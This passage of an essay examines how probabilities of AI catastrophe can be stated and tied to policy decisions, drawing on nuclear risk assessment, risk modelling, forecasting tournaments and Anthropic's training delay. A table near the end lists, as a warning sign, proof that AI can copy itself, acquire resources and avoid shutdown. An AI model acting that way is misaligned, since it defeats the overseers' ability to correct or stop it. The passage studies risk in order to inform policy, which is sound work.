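| "There will be no catastrophe" | Yager's | 3% | 32% |

Lohn acknowledges this and the larger problem that belief and plausibility are also attempts to "quantify the unknowable". He hopes for clearer discussion more than for greater accuracy. He proposes that officials keep asking experts for a probability, but also ask how strong the evidence is for the event and how strong it is against it.

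Officials may or may not find two numbers easier to use than one. Friedman and Zeckhauser found in an experiment that national security professionals could weigh a probability separately from the quality of the evidence, the range of reasonable opinion and the scope for learning more. But when the Defense Intelligence Agency added letters indicating confidence to its percentages in the 1970s, few readers liked them.

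A pair of numbers is also harder to act on. Suppose an official should act whenever the risk exceeds 5%. She should act if the belief is 10%, and should not if the plausibility is 2%. But with a belief of 0.1% and a plausibility of 99.7%, almost any threshold falls in between, and she has to decide for herself. She would at least know that research into the question might be worth funding. Lohn's extra questions would probably help her most if experts answered them in sentences, with reasons.

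### The mainframe maker's forecast

Forecasters can give an accurate probability and still be asking the wrong question. Harford takes an example from *Scenarios*, a 1996 book by Kees van der Heijden. Planners at a large mainframe maker had carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power, in millions of instructions per second, but hadn't thought seriously about what kind of machine would supply it. They could have forecast demand perfectly and still not foreseen that customers would want laptops and game consoles.

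Harford suspects that swapping p(doom) figures is a similarly poor way to begin a conversation about regulating AI. He has a point, but it could have helped to ask the planners how likely mainframes were to supply less than half of the world's computing power by 1990. Someone first had to imagine that alternative, which is why Harford says the planners should have hired a science-fiction writer.

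Forecasts of AI milestones can have the same fault. Narayanan and Kapoor think these are a more promising use of forecasting, because forecasters can build up a record on them. But they describe a question on the website Metaculus about whether machines would match human intelligence before 2040. More than 1,300 forecasters gave a combined probability of 96%. The question's detailed terms defined intelligence by scores on graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the 96% but thought it meant little for policy, since exam scores don't even show whether AI will replace workers.

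### Which policies depend on the number

Multiplying a tiny probability by an enormous loss can seem to justify almost anything. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a minute chance of eternal punishment is reason enough to believe in God. Some people include in the loss all the future lives that extinction would prevent, which makes it practically infinite and makes any other spending look trivial.

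The case for spending on AI risk doesn't depend on counting those future lives. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, counts only people alive today. American agencies value a life at about $10 million when they set safety rules, so removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 a person, more than a year's GDP per head. Jones assumes that spending could remove at most half of the extinction risk, and that spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of that removable part. The table shows the best share of GDP to spend each year for ten years. The figures for 0.5% and 1% are Jones's, and the others come from solving his equation with the same assumptions.

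| Extinction risk over the decade | Best share of GDP to spend |
|---|---|
| 0.2% | Nothing |
| 0.3% | About 3% |
| 0.5% | 8.3% |
| 1% | 15.8% |
| 2% | About 23% |

The dispute over the probability matters a great deal for a budget this large, because the best policy goes from spending nothing at 0.2% to spending nearly a sixth of the economy at 1%. *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research* argues that even a 1% chance of technology that humanity might not survive calls for urgent precautions. A reader who puts the chance at 0.01% could accept that principle and still oppose the spending.

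Jones's answer falls to zero at low risks because he assumes that safety is expensive, but some measures may be far cheaper. At $10 million each, the lives of 340 million Americans are worth $3,400 trillion. By the cost-loss rule, a measure that removes a tenth of the risk is worth buying if it costs less than a tenth of the probability times that sum. The costs below are invented for illustration.

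| Measure that removes a tenth of the risk | Cost | Worth buying if the risk is above |
|---|---|---|
| Accident reports and protection for whistleblowers | $1 billion | 0.0003% |
| Better security and defences against AI attacks | $100 billion | 0.03% |
| A long pause in AI development | $5 trillion | 1.5% |

Superforecasters in the 2022 tournament gave a median probability of 0.38% that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and AI experts gave 3%. An official could justify the first two measures on either estimate, but the pause only on the experts'. This fits Narayanan and Kapoor's advice to prefer policies that make sense across a range of estimates. But a government considering a pause can't rely on that advice, because it has to decide which estimate it believes.

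The table assumes that each measure works, but whether it does may be the harder question. Limiting who can obtain powerful AI would make it easier to monitor the few companies that had it, but *AI as Normal Technology* argues that it would also leave everyone dependent on a handful of models, so that one flaw or theft could do far more damage. If such a limit raises the overall risk, it is a bad policy whether p(doom) is 0.1% or 50%. A low p(doom) can also wrongly suggest that governments don't need to act, since some forecasters may have given a low figure because they expect governments to act.

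## Ways to state AI risk probabilities and tie them to decisions

American nuclear regulators withdrew their support for a well-known set of accident probabilities in 1979, but by 1995 they had made the method used to produce them official policy. They found it more useful for comparing designs and finding weak points than for announcing how safe nuclear power was. Researchers have proposed several ways to produce similarly useful numbers for AI, though there is little evidence yet that these would help governments make better decisions.

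### How probabilities entered nuclear regulation

The US Atomic Energy Commission, which promoted and regulated nuclear power, did not use accident probabilities at first. Engineers listed the accidents they considered credible, such as a loss of outside power, and designed each plant to withstand them. In 1953 General Electric, which ran the government's Hanford reactors, tried to calculate the chance that a chain of small malfunctions would cause a disaster. Bartel (2016), in *WASH-1400 The Reactor Safety Study*, recounts that the company realised within eight months that it couldn't get realistic figures. Its staff struggled to imagine every route to an accident, and its statisticians and engineers didn't know each other's fields.

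By the early 1970s engineers had a better tool, the fault tree, which works backwards from an accident to the combinations of failures that could cause it. Suppose a plant loses all power if the outside supply fails, which has a 1 in 10 chance each year, and the backup generator then doesn't start, which has a 1 in 100 chance. The combined chance is 1 in 1,000 a year. But if there is also a 1 in 200 chance each year that a flood knocks out both, the risk is about six times as high. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, and it is easy to miss.

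In 1972 the commission began the Reactor Safety Study, partly to persuade the public that meltdowns were very unlikely. More than 50 people worked on it for three years. The new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published the study in 1975 with a press release that put a nearby resident's chance of dying in a reactor accident at one in five billion a year.

Critics attacked the figures, and the NRC asked a panel led by the physicist Harold Lewis to review them. The panel praised the fault-tree method but couldn't tell whether the probabilities were too high or too low, and thought the stated margins of error were far too narrow. In January 1979, the NRC's chairman sent Congress a statement accepting these findings (Hendrie, 1979). The NRC withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary and said it no longer considered the overall risk figure reliable.

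The same statement supported wider use of the method. Staff could use it to rank possible accidents or compare designs, but not as the main basis for any regulatory decision. Comparisons are more reliable because some errors don't change them. Suppose a study gives one reactor design a 1 in 10,000 chance of a meltdown each year and another a 1 in 40,000 chance, and both figures are ten times too low because the analysts underestimated operators' mistakes. The second design is still a quarter as likely to melt down. But whether it is worth an extra $50 million depends on the actual risks.

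The NRC had few decisions to undo. Lewis (1979), an NRC lawyer and not the physicist, circulated a December 1978 staff survey that had found many documents mentioning the study but only a few licensing decisions in which it played a substantive part.

Two months after the NRC's statement, an accident destroyed a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The study had identified small coolant leaks and operator errors as major dangers, and both contributed to the accident. *The Reactor Safety Study*, by NRC historian Thomas Wellock, credits the accident with rescuing the method. Investigators called for regulators to use it more widely, and the NRC's *Use of Probabilistic Risk Assessment Methods in Nuclear Regulatory Activities* (1995) made wider use general policy.

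Under the 1995 policy, staff are to use probabilities alongside the older engineering rules, make estimates as realistic as practicable and publish the supporting data where appropriate. The policy also has a good answer to the complaint that numbers suggest false precision: the uncertainties "are not created by PRA [probabilistic risk assessment], but are often exposed by it." The older rules relied on probabilities too. Designers didn't have to plan for a rupture of the reactor vessel because regulators considered one too improbable.

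Several changes made the method acceptable, and a single history can't show which mattered most. Wellock emphasises the change in its purpose, since engineers no longer had to prove that reactors were the safest of all technologies and could use fault trees to make them safer. Staff also had failure data for many parts of a plant, and no decision had to rest on the probabilities alone. The accident helped by confirming some of the study's scenarios, although one accident couldn't confirm its numbers. The American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* warns that the method's eventual success can look inevitable, although it followed decades of frustration. A serious AI accident might persuade regulators in the same way, but only after the harm was done.

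### Modelling a harm step by step

*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) outlines a similar system for AI. Developers would write out the steps from a source of danger to a harm and estimate the chance and severity of each. Independent experts would audit the work, and a regulator would compare the result with a level of risk the government had decided in advance to tolerate. Developers already test what their models can do, but Touzet and colleagues point out that a test score is only an input to such an estimate. A model's score on a hacking test doesn't show whether anyone will use it against a power grid, or how long the outage would last.

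The figures in this example are invented.

| Step, within one year | Chance, if the earlier steps have happened |
|---|---|
| Criminals try to use an AI model to black out a city | 20% |
| The model's safeguards fail to stop them | 30% |
| They break into the grid's control system | 10% |
| Engineers fail to restore power within three days | 25% |
| **All four** | **0.15%** |

If the government tolerates a risk of up to 0.1% a year, the company's risk is too high. Halving the chance that its safeguards fail would lower the risk to 0.075%, which is within the limit.

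Errors in the four estimates multiply, just as the probabilities do. If every estimate is half what it should be, the true risk is 16 times higher, or 2.4%, and if every estimate is double, the true risk is about 0.009%. Errors in opposite directions partly cancel, so if each estimate is typically wrong by a factor of two and the errors are independent, the total is typically wrong by a factor of about four. The risk could then easily be anywhere from 0.04% to 0.6%, and the regulator can't tell whether the company passes. But the company still learns that halving the failure rate of its safeguards would halve this risk, however wrong the other three estimates are. The NRC allowed its staff to make this kind of comparison in 1979.

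Analysts can also go wrong by estimating each step separately. Criminals who are skilled enough to get past the safeguards are probably better than most at breaking into a grid. If their chance of breaking in is 30% instead of 10%, the overall probability triples to 0.45%. Touzet and colleagues complain that published attempts to quantify AI risk tend to overlook such links between steps.

A regulator also needs the total risk across all the ways a model could cause harm, and that total leaves out any scenario nobody has thought of. This is a bigger problem for AI than for reactors, because reactor engineers had the plant's blueprints, while AI developers train their systems without designing each part. Touzet and colleagues examined five industries, including aviation and finance, and found that all of them combine probabilities with firm guarantees against certain failures. They want the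 same for AI but acknowledge that developers can't yet give strong guarantees.

Policymakers would still have to decide how much risk to tolerate. That may be the hardest part politically, since a minister would have to announce what chance of a disaster is acceptable. The EU's code of practice already makes companies estimate risks, but they can do so in words rather than numbers.

### Asking insurers to price a story

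*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to address scenarios that nobody has thought of. One group would regularly write detailed accounts of possible AI catastrophes, and insurance underwriters, working independently, would estimate the probability and cost of each. Officials would receive a summary, and the process would then start again. Each round should identify some scenarios that had previously been missed.

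Suppose underwriters expect a particular disaster once in 200 years, at an average cost of $40 billion (both figures are invented). The expected loss is $200 million a year. A safeguard that halved the chance would save $100 million a year on average, so it would be worth buying at $50 million a year but not at $150 million.

American insurers already estimate their losses from a hypothetical terrorist attack without being asked how likely it is. In 2024 a federal programme asked them what they would lose if a car bomb spread radioactive caesium from a particular street corner in Atlanta at 11 o'clock on a Tuesday morning, and it specified the size of the bomb and the direction of the wind. An insurer can look up which buildings it covers near that corner, but there is no comparable record of the probability of an AI catastrophe.

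The proposal is supported by a mathematical model, not a trial. Under certain assumptions, the model gives better estimates when imagined disasters are added to past ones. Real underwriters may do less well. An insurer that underprices a policy loses money, but one that only advises the government doesn't have that reason to be careful. A vivid story can also seem more likely than a vague one, even though every added detail makes it less likely. Carpenter and colleagues want rich detail because it shows how a disaster might unfold and what might stop it, so they would need underwriters who don't overestimate a scenario's probability because it is vivid.

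### Warning signs and conditional forecasts

Governments could also prepare for particular warning signs. In *Conditional Trees*, a Forecasting Research Institute study, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters about which events would most change their estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100. Extinction meant the population falling below 5,000, with AI as a proximate cause. The researchers wrote 75 forecasting questions from the interviews. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how much it would change their estimate of extinction risk.

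A good warning sign has to be both informative and reasonably likely. Suppose a forecaster puts the risk of extinction at 2%. She gives some event a 10% chance, and would raise her estimate to 11% if it happened and lower it to 1% if it didn't. Learning whether it happened would move her estimate by 1.8 percentage points on average. For an event that would raise her estimate to 50% but has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening, the average change would be about 0.1 points.

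McCaslin and colleagues compared 13 of their questions with the ten most popular AI questions on two forecasting websites. Nine of the 13 were more informative than any of the ten popular ones. Among questions that resolve by 2030, theirs were nine times more informative on average, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. The table gives some of the scores, each as a share of the most information a question could provide.

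| Question | Where it came from | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Does AI cause large-scale deaths, with an ineffectual response? | Interviews | 6.34% |
| Do AI systems take away important freedoms from part of a country's population? | Interviews | 3.55% |
| Do machines match human intelligence? | Forecasting website | 0.14% |

The full version of the question about freedoms is much more precise. For example, the answer is yes if AI systems stop at least 5% of a country's voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election by 2030.

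Only eight forecasters took part, and they were predicting how they would change their own minds, which nobody can begin to check until around 2030. Even an informative event may not affect any decision if the estimated risk stays on the same side of the threshold for acting. If the event would move the estimate across that threshold, officials could agree on a response in advance instead of having to design one during a crisis.

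Conditional forecasts about policies are easy to misread. Suppose there is a 50% chance that worrying evidence about AI emerges. If it does, a licensing law has an 80% chance of passing, and the chance of a serious accident without the law is 20%. If it doesn't, the law has a 20% chance of passing, and the chance of an accident without it is 2%. Suppose also that the law cuts the risk by a quarter in either case. A forecaster who knew all this would give about a 12% chance of an accident if the law passes and about 6% if it doesn't. The law seems to double the risk because governments mostly pass it when the danger is already high. To learn what the law does, officials should ask forecasters to compare the risk in two futures that are identical until the vote, one in which the law passes and one in which it fails.

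AI systems could answer hundreds of conditional questions cheaply, but their reliability is still uncertain. They did significantly worse on such questions in a test in about 2025, and they have improved at ordinary forecasting since then. Building a track record is also hard. If one forecast assumes a law passes and another assumes it doesn't, only one can ever be scored, because nobody finds out what would have happened otherwise.

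### A six-week delay worth two or three days

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model from November to January. News outlets reported the delay, and Axios put it in a headline, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). In the passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei wrote that Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. He called a six-week delay "very substantial" in an industry where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

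The next day Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimated that Anthropic's delay of one training run would postpone dangerous AI capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thought this was slightly too low. Anthropic had not stopped its research. Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027* and favours a pause in AI research. He also used the model behind this estimate to assess waiting periods, during which a company may not use a new AI model to help develop more capable ones. Amodei had proposed a legal minimum of 60 to 90 days, and Anthropic is trying 14 days as an experiment.

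| Measure | What it postpones | Median delay |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week pretraining delay | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days |
| 14-day waiting period | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
| 60–90-day waiting period | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months |

The figures for waiting periods assume that companies apply the wait to every new model for years, and Lifland stresses that the figures are very uncertain. Gould and Bostock (2026) found in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. They also used the AI Futures Project's model, so their result isn't independent confirmation.

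Lifland's estimate came too late to affect the training delay. If Anthropic's aim was to give the world more time, the same estimate, made earlier, would have been a strong argument for putting the effort into waiting periods instead. But Amodei's stated aim was better security and alignment, so Anthropic needed to estimate how much the delay would reduce the risks. Suppose the delay cost $3 billion and a theft of the weights would do $500 billion of harm (both figures are invented). The delay would be worth its cost if the extra security work cut the chance of theft by more than 0.6 percentage points. The passage announcing the delay gives no such estimate, even though Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects the idea that building AI is like "rolling a set of grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. If the risk depends on people's choices, the most useful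 estimates are of how much each choice would change it.

In an earlier essay, Amodei hoped that slowing down might gain "an extra year or two" before critical capabilities arrive. Gould and Bostock estimate that the proposed law's 60-day wait would gain about four months before superintelligence. Legislators who share Amodei's aim can therefore see, before they vote, that they would probably need a longer wait or additional measures.

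### Rewriting "a 10% chance of doom"

A newspaper that wants to report a "10% chance of doom" could do much better in four sentences. This version uses Evan Hubinger's estimate.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, puts the chance that AI will kill everyone by September 2036 at more than 10%. This is his personal judgement, with no past cases to check it against. He considers the risk from present models low. In a 2022 tournament, the median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3% among AI experts and about 0.4% among forecasters with strong track records.

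Even a headline has room for the event, date, source and number: "Anthropic researcher puts chance of AI killing everyone by 2036 above 10%".

A minister also needs to know which decision depends on the number. The middle column below contains a note about two possible measures, with invented thresholds. The last column shows how well experiments support including each part of the note.

| Part | What the minister reads | Experimental support |
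|---|---|---|
| Event | AI is the immediate cause of at least 10% of the world's people dying | Indirect |
| Date | By September 2036 | None |
| Number | Over 10% | Good, except for very small chances |
| Source | Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, whose estimate was for human extinction | None |
| Other estimates | About 0.8% (expert panel) and 2% (AI systems) | Mixed |
| Basis | Judgement, with no past cases | Some |
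| What would change it | Proof that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down | Some |
| Decision | Compulsory security tests are worth the cost above 0.5%; a six-month halt is worth it above 5% | Good for simple choices |

The other estimates come from the Forecasting Research Institute's figures for 2030 and 2050, assuming the risk grows evenly between those years. Sceptical forecasters said the proof about copying and shutdown would raise their own estimate tenfold, but Hubinger or the panel might respond differently.

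The security tests are worth their cost on all three estimates, so the minister can approve them without deciding who is right. The halt is worth it only if Hubinger's estimate is closer to the truth than the panel's. Before deciding on the halt, she should ask why his estimate is more than ten times theirs.

The best-supported advice, based on the experiments with climate reports and icy roads, is to give a number and say what would be lost by acting and by not acting. Defining the event has only indirect support, from evidence that many people misunderstood what a chance of rain refers to. The evidence on showing a spread of estimates is mixed, because ranges barely reduced trust in official statistics but people more often ignored an inflation forecast that looked imprecise. National security professionals were able to weigh the quality of the evidence, and the scope for learning more,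 separately from the probability. Nobody seems to have tested a complete note like this one. Researchers could give some officials the note and others only the 10% figure, then ask both groups which of the two measures they would approve.
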